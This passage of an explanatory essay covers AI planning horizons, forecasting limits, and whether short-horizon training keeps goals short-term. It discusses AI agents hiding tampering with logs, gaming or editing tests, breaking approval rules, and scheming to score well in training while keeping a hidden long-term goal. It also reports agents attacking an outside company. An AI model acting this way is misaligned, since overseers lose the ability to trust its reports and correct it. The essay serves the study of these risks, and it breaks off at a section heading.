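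Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the ideal test as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then asking it to forecast them. This would avoid waiting several decades for results, if the training data contained no hints about those events. But history happened only once, so an AI that forecast it well might still have been lucky. Some subjects may also be unusually hard to forecast. The essay notes that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, an error that could affect many other long-range forecasts.

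Like the hospitals' overseer, the planners also need to know what difference their choice would make. Cities that build desalination plants tend to be short of water already, so an AI might correctly predict that a city with a plant will probably face shortages, but it would be wrong to conclude that the plant causes them. About a year before the essay appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on "if this happens, how likely is that?" questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Planners can't rerun a city's history to see what a decision changed, but Lee and colleagues can do this in Freeciv. They reload a saved game, change a civilisation's government or add 500 gold to its treasury, and see what happens, which lets them score forecasts about the decision's effects.

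A published forecast can also change what it predicts. Shevlane thinks AI forecasts probably already have a small effect on financial markets, because some of Mantic's customers use them to trade. The effect could be much larger if many people trusted the same forecaster.

A bank might have a 10% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic. If a forecast of 10% keeps them calm and a forecast of 95% makes them panic, either forecast would be accurate once published. But the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the alarming one. An AI trained only for accuracy would therefore be rewarded for causing the panic, even if all it could do was publish forecasts.

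A developer could reduce this incentive by keeping a random selection of forecasts secret and training the AI only on those. This would work for a forecast about whether a bank will fail next month, but the developer would have to keep the reservoir forecast secret for 30 years before using it for training.

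## When does planning further ahead help, and when does it hurt?

An agent that looks further ahead takes more consequences into account, but it has to rely on less accurate predictions. Whether this helps or hurts overall depends on how well the agent understands its surroundings.

Imagine a shop owner choosing between two suppliers, one of which would save her £1,000 every month. She doesn't know which, so she forecasts the difference in cost between them for each of the next 12 months. Her forecast for the first month is typically off by £1,200, and the typical error grows by 20% each month. If she goes by the first month alone, she picks the right supplier 80% of the time. If she adds up the first four months, she is right 89% of the time. But if she adds up all 12, she is right only 77% of the time, because the errors in the later months are so large compared with the savings.

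She could do even better by giving the later months less weight instead of ignoring them. The best weights in this example shrink by a factor of 1.44 each month, which is a discount factor of about 0.69, and raise her success rate to 93%. She cares as much about a pound saved in December as about one saved in January. So a planner can have good reason to discount the future even when later gains count just as much toward its goal.

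### When a shorter horizon gives better plans

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studied this effect in agents that learn from data where their actions lead. Each agent works out which plan, meaning a rule for what to do in every state, would be best if its estimates were exactly right, then follows that plan in the real environment. The paper uses two discount factors. The true objective has a fixed one, and the agent plans with another, which a developer can choose.

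A discount factor γ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 means 10 steps and 0.99 means 100. If N is the horizon of the true objective and H is the planning horizon, their bound on how much the agent loses compared with the best possible plan becomes

loss ≤ R × [(N − H) + 2H² × √(C / 2n)]

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, and n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. C grows slowly with the number of states, actions and plausible plans. The bound holds with high probability.

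The term N − H is the cost of being short-sighted, and it falls to zero as the planning horizon approaches the true one. The other term is the cost of an inaccurate model. It rises with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as the agent collects data. If we treat C as constant, the total is smallest when

H = ¼ × √(2n / C)

Quadrupling the data therefore doubles the best planning horizon. For a problem with ten states and two actions, C is at most about 13.6 (at 95% confidence). With that value, the best horizon is 3 steps when n is 1,000 and 30 steps when n is 100,000.

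The bound is too loose for these numbers to be taken literally. With n at 1,000 and a true horizon of 100 steps, it guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 98.5 out of a possible 100. The theorem is useful for predicting the direction of the effect, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

Jiang and colleagues also explain why a long horizon makes an agent more vulnerable to bad data. When γ is 0, only one plan can be best, taking the highest immediate reward in every state, regardless of the data about where actions lead. When γ is close to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans in the ten-state problem could be best, and the agent must choose among them using noisy estimates.

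The experiments used 1,000 random problems of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99. The agents learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions. They could do better by planning with a discount factor below 0.99, and the best value tended to rise as they got more data. In a related test, as the planning horizon grew, agents kept scoring better in their own estimated version of the environment, but their scores in the real one first improved and then got worse. An overseer who judged plans by running them in the agent's own simulator would therefore prefer a horizon that was too long.

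These are tiny artificial environments, but later research supports the same idea. A low discount factor can act as regularisation, a restriction that keeps a learner from mistaking noise for a pattern. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) worked out how the benefit depends on the problem. An agent whose actions barely affect what happens next loses little by ignoring the future. For example, a system that recommends films can treat each recommendation separately if today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's. They also found that short horizons may help most when the agent can't see everything relevant, which is the case in most practical problems.

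A longer horizon never hurts an agent with a perfect model of a finite environment. Lefebvre and Durand note that the best plan stops changing above some discount factor. An agent's predictions can also be more reliable in some parts of an environment than in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), an agent learned how quickly its errors built up around each state and adjusted its look-ahead to match. It learned more efficiently than methods without this adjustment. A single limit on the horizon would be too long in some situations and too short in others.

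This gives Barak and Edelman some support, because a short-sighted system can outperform a far-sighted one when data is scarce. But Jiang and colleagues judge every agent by the long-run objective. Planning over a short horizon helps the agents pursue a distant goal more competently, so the results don't show that the goal itself should be short-term. The results also imply that the best planning horizon will lengthen as agents learn more.

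### The optimiser's curse

An agent that compares many plans also tends to overestimate the one it chooses, even if its forecasts are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, because this method favors options whose estimates happened to be too high.

In the simplest case, all the plans are equally good, and the estimates have independent errors that follow the same bell curve. The more plans the agent considers, the more it overrates the winner:

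| Plans considered | Winner overrated by (standard deviations of the error) | If one standard deviation is £50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | £0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | £42 million |
| 10 | 1.54 | £77 million |
| 100 | 2.51 | £125 million |

Smith and Winkler give figures for up to ten plans, and the same calculation produces the figure for 100.

If forecast errors grow with distance, an agent will overrate its chosen plan by more when it plans further ahead. Suppose a forecast is typically off by £10 million after one year, and each further year adds an independent error of the same size. After 25 years the typical error is £10 million × √25, or £50 million. An agent choosing among 100 plans would overrate the one it picks by about £25 million if the plans ran for one year, and by about £125 million if they ran for 25 years.

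When all the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. The mistake becomes expensive when the agent compares them with something more predictable. Suppose a short-term project is certain to be worth £100 million, while the 25-year plans are all actually worth nothing. If the agent considers ten such plans, there is a 21% chance that at least one looks better than the project. With 100 plans, the chance is 90%. Searching harder makes this agent's decisions worse, so a more powerful planner may not choose better long-term plans.

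The curse is weaker when the plans differ in true value. If three plans are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.85. The original article gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after finding an error in their simulation, so the curse weakens more slowly than they first reported. The curse is also weaker when plans share the same errors, because those errors don't favour one plan over another. For example, every plan for developing an oil field may depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

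Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what is normal for plans of that kind, as a well-calibrated agent would. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. An agent can look up how hundreds of earlier week-long plans turned out, but it has very little evidence about 25-year plans. A developer who can't estimate the right correction may reasonably prefer to limit how far ahead the agent plans. Human judgement doesn't avoid the problem, because an overseer who approves the best-looking of many proposed steps under MONA will also tend to overrate it.

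### Looking a short way ahead and replanning

Much of this trouble comes from committing to a plan. Engineers often avoid this with receding-horizon control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, takes only the first step, observes what happened and plans again. Errors in the later steps do limited damage because the controller replaces those steps before reaching them. An executive who revises a ten-year strategy every month is doing something similar.

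*HaM-World* (2026) tested how far ahead such a planner should look. It took agents that had already learned four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and changed only the number of steps they looked ahead. The best number was between 6 and 14 on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was between 8.8% and 85.8% lower than at the usual setting of 6, and planning took several times as long. The planner considered the same number of candidate plans at every length, so some of the decline may be due to a less thorough search as well as worse predictions.

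A short look-ahead has an obvious weakness, which a battery shows well. The battery holds 10 units of electricity that would sell for 20p each tonight or 30p each tomorrow morning. A planner whose look-ahead ends at midnight sees no value in leftover charge, so it sells everything tonight for £2 and misses the £3 it could have had. Designers deal with this by adding an estimate of what the final state is worth:

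score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r₍H−1₎ + γᴴV

V is the estimated value of everything that happens after the last planned step. If V assigns 30p to each stored unit, the planner keeps the battery charged without planning past midnight.

This brings back the long-term objective. If V were perfectly accurate, an agent could look one step ahead and still behave optimally over an endless future. *HaM-World* uses TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 for comparison. TD-MPC2 looks only three steps ahead in its official version, but it also learns an estimate of later reward. DreamerV3 doesn't look ahead at all while it runs, because it has already learned from imagined sequences during training. An inspector who only counted look-ahead steps would wrongly conclude that both agents were short-sighted. To limit the optimisation horizon, a developer has to limit what V includes or replace V, as MONA does with the overseer's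 approval.

Estimating V doesn't require detailed foresight. A chess player can see that an extra rook is good without knowing how the game will end, and a company can value a loyal customer without predicting each purchase. This weakens the argument that long-term planning must fail because details are unpredictable. But the agent still has to learn V, which is hard if the relevant outcomes take decades to arrive.

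In some problems, an agent can ignore the distant future without doing any worse. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a study of energy storage, calls a planning window long enough if the best near-term decisions stay the same whatever happens to prices after it ends. For example, if high prices tomorrow evening make it worth emptying the battery completely, next week's prices don't affect how much to charge it today. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) similarly defines a length beyond which even perfect information about the future adds no profit, so limiting an agent to that length wouldn't reduce its profit. But a company's reputation, debts and staff carry over from day to day, so a company probably needs a much longer window, or a good V.

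### How far ahead skilled people plan

People also seem to plan further ahead as they become more skilled. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. They fitted a computer model of the players' thinking, which searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions using simple features of the board. In the fitted model, better players searched further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on mobile phones.

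This fits the results for machines, since players who evaluate positions more accurately gain more from looking further ahead. Like the machines, players need a rough score for the position where their search stops. But the rules never change, and players find out within minutes whether a plan worked. The study is therefore good evidence about skill in this kind of environment, but it provides little evidence about whether the best executives or ministers plan further ahead than average ones.

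### How many steps an AI agent can complete

An agent that works on a long task has to carry out its plan as well as make it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with the case where an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't recover from a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is then

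H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If p is 99%, the agent has even odds of completing about 69 steps, and raising p to 99.9% increases that to about 693. Barak and Edelman used the same arithmetic to argue that long-term training is hard, but it also means that halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish. Tiny improvements on each step can therefore produce large improvements on long tasks.

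Even odds are a low standard, however. To succeed 80% of the time, the agent that is 99% accurate at each step can take only about 22 steps.

Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving each one a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time.

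The models did worse than the formula suggests because their accuracy fell as they went on. This happened partly because they copied their own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

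Reasoning also helped models do more steps at once. Given a whole list of words in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,750 steps and Gemini one in about 540. Sinha and colleagues point out that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for real work, where an agent also has to choose among many possible actions and can often correct itself.

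METR measures more realistic tasks by how long they take skilled people. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people an hour, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the same chance on tasks that take 5 hours and 20 minutes. This task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months in METR's earlier work. METR later found that a modelling assumption had inflated the results for recent models by up to 20%.

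The measure has since reached its ceiling. In May 2026, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it didn't consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust either. We therefore can't use these results to tell how much further the strongest models have advanced.

An agent with a 16-hour horizon has only even odds of completing a 16-hour task. Under the constant-accuracy formula, it would have a 99% success rate only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. This estimate is rough, because real agents fix some of their mistakes and some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. But it shows why a company might want to check frequently on even an agent with a long horizon.

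### Incoherence and forgotten rules

It also matters how agents fail. An agent that consistently works towards the wrong result is dangerous in a different way from one that makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these possibilities by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

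Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. Incoherence is the share of the average squared error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10 and a model's answers average 12 with a standard deviation of 1, its incoherence is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. If the answers average 10.5 with a standard deviation of 2, its incoherence is 4/(0.25 + 4), or 94%.

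Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because longer tasks are usually harder, the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally successful. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers describe as noisy.

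They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, there is less reason to worry about the long-term scheming that Cohen and colleagues describe, and more reason to worry about unpredictable failures in long tasks.

The evidence doesn't go quite that far, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even as the error from bias grows. Suppose an agent's error is 10 on a short task, with half from variance, and 30 on a longer task, with 70% from variance. The agent is more incoherent on the longer task, but its error from bias has also risen, from 5 to 9.

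The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the tasks' objectives were meaningfully misspecified. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if developers rewarded the wrong thing. A company that tells an agent to maximise its reported value has that problem. Averaging several attempts made the models more coherent, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

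Agents can also lose track of earlier instructions. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy an inbox and to get approval before deleting any emails. After a lot of other work, the user asks the agent to continue with the inbox, and it starts deleting emails without approval.

They tested seven models on 103 situations like this, involving email, finance, files and other tools. In 11.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 completed the task safely when the user repeated the rule but broke it when it appeared only earlier in a long conversation. The rates for the other models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. Length clearly contributed. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of cases when the rule was far back in a long conversation and in 1.0% when the conversation was short. Nobody was trying to trick the agents. The long conversations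 contained only about 6,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

Small risks like these add up over many opportunities, just as small error rates do over many steps. They are a good reason to break up long tasks or repeat the rules, but they don't require limiting how distant an agent's goals are. Shen and colleagues also built a system that stores safety rules separately, reminds the agent of the relevant ones and checks its actions before they take effect. With this system, GPT-5.5 had no such failures in their tests and completed more tasks safely.

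### Why finishing a long task isn't foresight

The running-total experiment tested how long a model can keep working, separately from how well it can plan ahead. GPT-5 could add up more than 2,000 numbers without predicting anything, because the researchers had supplied the whole plan. Real projects demand more judgement, but they also give an agent feedback along the way. A coding agent can run the code, read the error message and try again, so it may finish a week's work without predicting what will happen days ahead.

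An agent that forecasts a tax reform's effects in 2050 gets no such help, and making each step more accurate won't supply missing information about the next 24 years. The rise in METR's task horizons is therefore not evidence that models can foresee distant consequences. It is consistent with Barak and Edelman's claim about the limits of foresight and with the finding that models forecast poorly 150 turns ahead in Freeciv.

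The ability to work for a long time is still connected to the ability to plan far ahead. An agent that can keep working for weeks can run experiments and collect data, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that more data makes longer planning worthwhile. This should happen fastest in fields where experiments are quick, such as software, and much more slowly in diplomacy or the design of institutions.

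Endurance also makes an agent with a distant goal more dangerous. Even if it forecasts poorly, an agent that can reliably get through the steps could seek money or access by trial and error, adjusting as it goes, like a receding-horizon controller.

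## Do systems trained on short tasks keep short-term goals?

Developers might hope to prevent an agent from developing long-term goals by training it only on short tasks. Barak and Edelman think such training is unlikely to produce a long-term goal by accident. Paul Christiano replied to their essay by describing two ways this could happen.

### When a long-term goal should emerge

Barak and Edelman expect developers to train many powerful systems on objectives that depend only on a short stretch of output, as in next-word prediction. They claim that a long-term goal will consistently emerge from such training only if it correlates with success on the short-term objective or helps to cause that success. They think we can model a trained system as a maximiser of its training objective, which gives us no reason to expect an unrelated goal to emerge consistently.

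Barak and Edelman discuss an AI programmer that earns a reward in training whenever a piece of its code passes the tests. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its own later work. The worry is that it could write a faulty test, accepting a low reward for that task in order to collect easy rewards on later ones. Barak and Edelman think this worry is unfounded because the training maximised the reward for each task separately, not the total across tasks.

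They make the same point about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the word "blah". Training penalises a language model for each word, and the penalty is larger when the model gave that word a lower probability. Suppose the penalty is 3 points for an ordinary word, 15 for each of the first ten "blah"s, and almost nothing for every later "blah", because by then the model gives it a high probability. The total is then 300 points for a hundred ordinary words and about 150 for a hundred "blah"s. A model whose goal was the lowest total would fill the page with "blah", but GPT-3 doesn't do this.

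Both examples show that training did not reward the longer plan. They are weaker evidence about the systems' goals, because training can reward several goals equally, as with Carlsmith's gold coins. GPT-3 may not be choosing words for the sake of a score. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that a series of short training episodes could accidentally produce an AI with long-term goals. They expect avoiding this to be easier than aligning an AI that is meant to care about the long term.

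Vanessa Kosoy suggested that an AI might treat its short-term task as a means to its own long-term goals. Such an AI could behave well in training and differently afterwards. When Barak asked where those goals would come from, she compared training to evolution, as Carlsmith does. Christiano answers the same question more specifically.

### Penalties for cheating that comes to light late

In *Mechanism 1*, one of his comments on the essay, Christiano imagines a company whose AI writes excellent code. The AI learned its skills from quick feedback and understands the business as a whole no better than a person does. The company could review the code without running it, with the AI explaining its decisions, or run it and see what users say in the first hour. Christiano expects running the code to work much better, especially when the AI is a better programmer than its reviewers, so companies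 will feel pressure to do that.

But rewarding good results in the first hour also rewards code that hides bad results, for example by interfering with logs or user reports. The company may discover this much later, perhaps by talking to users directly or noticing that customers aren't coming back. It would then be tempted to label these cases as failures and train the AI on them. The AI could learn from this not to tamper, or it could learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would eventually catch.

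A company might train an AI to do hour-long tasks and correct the problems it finds. If the AI learned to avoid being caught, it would have to consider what might be discovered weeks after a task ended, so the corrections would have produced an AI that plans further ahead than the company wanted. Christiano fears that if the company keeps training away every problem it can find, the problems it can't correct will remain.

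He points out that this could happen even if nobody trained on the late discoveries. Suppose 5% of AI systems have long-term goals, and the other 95% have short-term goals and keep taking opportunities to tamper. If companies catch and withdraw half of the remaining short-term systems each year but never catch the long-term ones, the share with long-term goals rises to 63% after five years and 98% after ten.

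That calculation leaves out systems that don't tamper. Suppose 90% are hasty cheats, 5% are patient cheats and 5% are honest. After ten years of the same withdrawals, the survivors are almost evenly split between patient cheats and honest systems. The withdrawals remove hasty cheats but don't change the ratio of patient cheats to honest systems, which still depends on what training produced. Late penalties are therefore most worrying if patient cheating is easier to learn than honesty, and this argument alone doesn't establish whether it is.

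In 2022, Christiano "wildly" guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. He gave no separate figure for the further step to long-term goals.

Edelman objected that Christiano's scenario required people to ignore the danger he was describing. Either most of society would dismiss the researchers who raised the alarm, or companies would accept the danger because their competitors did. In both cases, he thought, the AI would have to hide its tampering almost perfectly, or the damage would alarm people and hurt profits. He compared a misaligned AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which companies already spend money to prevent because they bear much of the cost. Carbon emissions are harder to control because the costs fall mostly on others.

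Christiano replied that the AI wouldn't need to be good at tampering at first. If tampering became common enough to affect profits, a developer could quickly train it away, and he worries about this quick fix. His reply seems right on this point, because the mechanism begins when someone notices the tampering. But Edelman's point about costs still matters, since a company that expects hidden failures to cost it money has a reason to look for a better fix.

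Barak questioned whether companies would keep training a system after releasing it. He estimated that a worker reads about 2 million tokens a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. That equals 500,000 years of a worker's reading (he wrote 5 million in the essay, apparently a slip), so the AI would have little left to learn on the job. He would keep training separate from deployment so that the AI has no stake in how the company uses its code.

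This would protect a released system from late penalties. But Christiano expected that if the system behaved worse in use than in training, its developers would have a reason to train it further. Even if they didn't, they could include the incidents in the training data for its successor, which would then learn from failures that took months to discover.

### When many goals produce the same behaviour

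Christiano's other mechanism doesn't depend on late penalties. Suppose an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training and understands that training will change the goal if it scores badly. It then tries to score well to keep the goal. Almost any long-term goal would give an AI this reason to score well, but very few short-term goals lead to consistently high scores, the obvious one being the goal of scoring well. Training could therefore produce either kind of goal, and Christiano thought only experience would show which was more common.

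This would satisfy Barak and Edelman's condition in a way they didn't discuss. The long-term goal is correlated with success in training because the AI works to make it so.

If a short-term goal and a long-term goal would lead to the same good behaviour in training, a developer can't use that behaviour to work out which goal the AI has. A developer who initially thought a long-term goal was half as likely as a short-term one should still think so after a million good results. Changing the reward doesn't help either, because an AI that is trying to score well will adopt whatever behaviour is now rewarded.

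Christiano called this speculative but plausible. In 2022, he guessed there was a 25% chance that it would become a serious issue soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes. He expected to learn much more over the following five to ten years, as AI systems became intelligent enough for the problem to arise.

Edelman agreed that the story was plausible but gave several reasons to doubt it:

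- Nobody had good enough theories or examples to predict which goals training would favour, so predictions about this were probably far off.
- If the part of an AI that represents its goal turned out to be separate from the rest, developers might be able to push that part towards short-term goals.
- An AI with a suitable short-term goal can learn what works from all of its training. An AI with a long-term goal has to work out during each task why scoring well serves that goal and how to do it, so it should score somewhat worse.
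- For only AIs with long-term goals to be powerful, this would have to happen almost every time.

Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if systems developed long-term goals only sometimes. But developers might not be able to tell which systems had them. They might also find that systems trying to maximise reward tampered too much to be useful, and keep the ones that didn't. If some of those were behaving well to serve a long-term goal, the developers would be unknowingly selecting for such goals.

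Barak also argued that the way developers train large models is almost incompatible with long-term goals, because training takes an enormous number of small updates and each needs a score that arrives quickly. Christiano accepted that this makes AIs worse at complex skills that can only be judged over long periods. But a language model learns a good deal about how events unfold over years just by predicting the next word, and an AI can have a long-term goal without being good at long-term planning.

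### Goals that outlast the training episode

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks why a model might care about anything that happens after an episode ends. He defines an episode as the span of time over which an action's consequences can affect the training updates. If training lasts from January to July, no episode can be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after training ends can influence an update. An episode can be much shorter than the training run, and it can be longer than the unit that developers call an episode.

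One reason a model's goals may extend beyond the training episode is that goals don't naturally come with a time limit. A model that gets five minutes for each maths problem may learn the goal of solving the problem, and still pursue it after the five minutes are up. It may also learn a limit that isn't measured in time. For example, an assistant that learned to finish every job within 100 clicks has no obvious deadline in days when it works in the real world.

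However, training penalises long-term goals whenever they interfere with the short task. Carlsmith imagines the maths model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. Even if the letter made an eventual solution more likely, the model would get no reward.

Developers could deliberately look for goals that extend past the training episode. They could offer a model that collects gold coins a choice between some coins now and more coins after the episode, then train it not to wait. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this while the model doesn't understand that it is in training. Once the model understands this, if it wants coins over all time, it might take the coins now to avoid being changed, and the developers would learn nothing about its goal.

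Carlsmith is less sure that training could turn a short-term goal into a long-term one just because an AI with a long-term goal would try harder to score well. Training makes many tiny changes, and each usually has to improve the score. A slightly longer horizon may bring no benefit if the AI still can't protect its goal over that period. He gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the man's brain would make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out that small changes could eventually produce a long-term goal, because people have wrongly thought that eyes couldn't evolve through small steps.

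He also doubts that an AI can always do a task equally well when it has an ulterior motive. Suppose two people apply for a job on a factory farm, an animal rights advocate who plans to donate the wages and a man who enjoys the work. The advocate would probably do the job worse, because the compassion that motivates him also makes the work harder for him. This supports Edelman's expectation that an AI with a suitable short-term goal would score better. But this is far from always true, since spies often do well in governments they despise.

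Carlsmith thinks longer episodes probably make longer-term goals more likely. A model that trains on month-long tasks gets more practice thinking about distant consequences, and it might come to care about some of them. He admits that part of this view is an intuition he can't justify. Even a year-long episode gives a model no direct reason to care about the next century, so a very distant goal would still need another explanation.

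Developers also encourage long-term concern on purpose. A company that trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb, even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The training may use only short conversations, but the company hopes the model will care about harm that happens long after they end. A developer who wanted purely short-term goals would have to give up this concern or protect against delayed harm in some other way.

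### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

Experiments can partly answer whether systems trained on short tasks keep short-term goals. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. As Carlsmith describes it, the agent can either take 1 unit of reward today or give 10 units to tomorrow's agent. Over 100 days, an agent that always gives earns 990 units and one that always takes earns 100. But the researchers set the discount factor to 0, which means only today's reward counts, so the agent should always take.

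Standard learning algorithms kept short-term goals. That result could change completely when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still learned only from its immediate reward. But a learner that had been giving up immediate reward to increase its later reward had more in total when the learners were compared, so the process copied it.

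Q-learning, a common method, sometimes failed even without any such outer loop. It keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually gives will usually have received a gift the day before, so giving appears to bring a high reward. In one set of five agents, three learned to take, and two learned to give almost 90% of the time.

In the other test, the learner forecasts two random numbers that average zero, so the best forecast for both is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. This false forecast adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error later, so it reduces error in the long run if that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary training did not lead learners to make the false forecast, but population-based training could.

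Krueger and colleagues then simulated a system that recommends content. It could improve its score by predicting users' clicks better or by changing the users to make them easier to predict. Population-based training led to earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. They tried to remove the incentive by constantly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from the later effects of its own actions. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommendation system.

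These learners are far simpler than a modern language model, and it would be an overstatement to say that any of them had a goal. The results also don't contradict Barak and Edelman, since long-term behaviour emerged because it was correlated with success. But the correlation came from a part of the training process that a designer could easily overlook. Someone who saw a discount factor of 0 in the code would have wrongly concluded that the learners wouldn't develop long-term behaviour.

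The same could happen outside a laboratory. If a company compares several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that retains the most subscribers after a year, it selects for effects that take a year to appear, even if each version was trained only on single replies. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to influence models much less than direct training does, but how much less depends on how many versions the company compares and how often.

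In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in narrow ways during production training also misbehaved more widely. This counts against the idea that a trained system simply maximises its training objective, because the behaviour went beyond what the training had rewarded. But misbehaving in more situations does not imply having longer-term goals, since a model could cheat at every task and have no goal that lasts beyond each one. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is ambiguous for the same reason.

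### Which experiment would tell

A short training horizon removes the direct reward for long-term plans, provided that no outer loop or late penalty restores it. MONA is designed to provide this benefit. It is still a conjecture that the model's own goals then stay short-term. The training horizon probably gives some indication of how far ahead a model's goals extend, but Krueger and colleagues' tests measure behaviour in toy settings, and Christiano's percentages were guesses about models that didn't yet exist.

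An experiment could test the effect of late penalties fairly directly. Researchers would train copies of a model on the same short tasks and penalise one group for any tampering discovered within a week. They would then give that group opportunities to tamper in ways that would come to light at different times:

| What the model learned | Discovery within a day | Discovery within a week | Discovery after a month |
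|---|---|---|---|
| Not to tamper | Rare tampering | Rare tampering | Rare tampering |
| Not to get caught | Rare tampering | Rare tampering | Frequent tampering |

A control group that received penalties only for tampering discovered within an hour would show whether the late penalties had made the difference.

To test whether the training horizon predicts the goal horizon more generally, researchers could train copies of a model that differ in how far back reward flows, then use Carlsmith's coin offer to give each copy a choice between a reward now and a larger result later. If goals follow training, copies trained with one-hour horizons should ignore results a day away, and copies trained with one-week horizons should sometimes wait for them. If the one-hour copies instead gave up reward for results a month away, their goals would extend beyond their training horizon. Researchers would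 need many trials, because even 300 refusals in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that a copy accepts such offers less than about 1% of the time.

Christiano's argument about hidden long-term goals is harder to test, because a model that recognises the experiment could refuse every offer. Researchers could compare copies of the model that know about their training with copies that don't. They could also give some copies a long-term goal and check whether the test detects it. Carlsmith warns that experiments with planted goals may not show how often such goals arise naturally. A test that reliably detected planted goals could still be used on ordinary models, though goals that had survived training by staying hidden might be harder to detect.

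## Does a checkable goal keep an agent within bounds?

Developers can check an agent's work even when they can't see how far ahead its goals extend. But an agent can still go out of bounds when its job ends as soon as the work passes, even though it seems to have little reason to do anything except the job. Agents have looked up answers and tampered with tests to get a pass, and in July 2026 hundreds of them attacked an outside company, largely to find out how their work would be scored.

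### What a test can miss

Suppose an online shop charges £5 for delivery on orders under £50 and nothing on orders of £50 or more. An agent writes the code that calculates the charge, and earns a reward if the code passes two tests. The tests check that delivery costs £5 on a £20 order and nothing on an £80 order.

Code that wrongly charges for an order of exactly £50 will pass these tests, because neither uses that amount. Code that ignores the rule and just returns the two expected answers will also pass. If someone adds a third test that mistakenly requires a £5 charge at £50, correct code will fail and only incorrect code will earn the reward. An agent that can edit the tests, or the program that reports their results, can pass without writing any working code.

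Better tests would fix some of this, but they would still check only what the code does, not whether the agent wrote it, copied it from someone's private files or broke into another computer to get it.

A check also becomes less reliable when an agent can try repeatedly. If faulty code has a 1% chance of passing, the check is fairly reliable for a programmer who submits once. But an agent that submits 100 different faulty versions has a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Training involves far more attempts and reinforces the ones that pass.

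### Is checking easier than producing?

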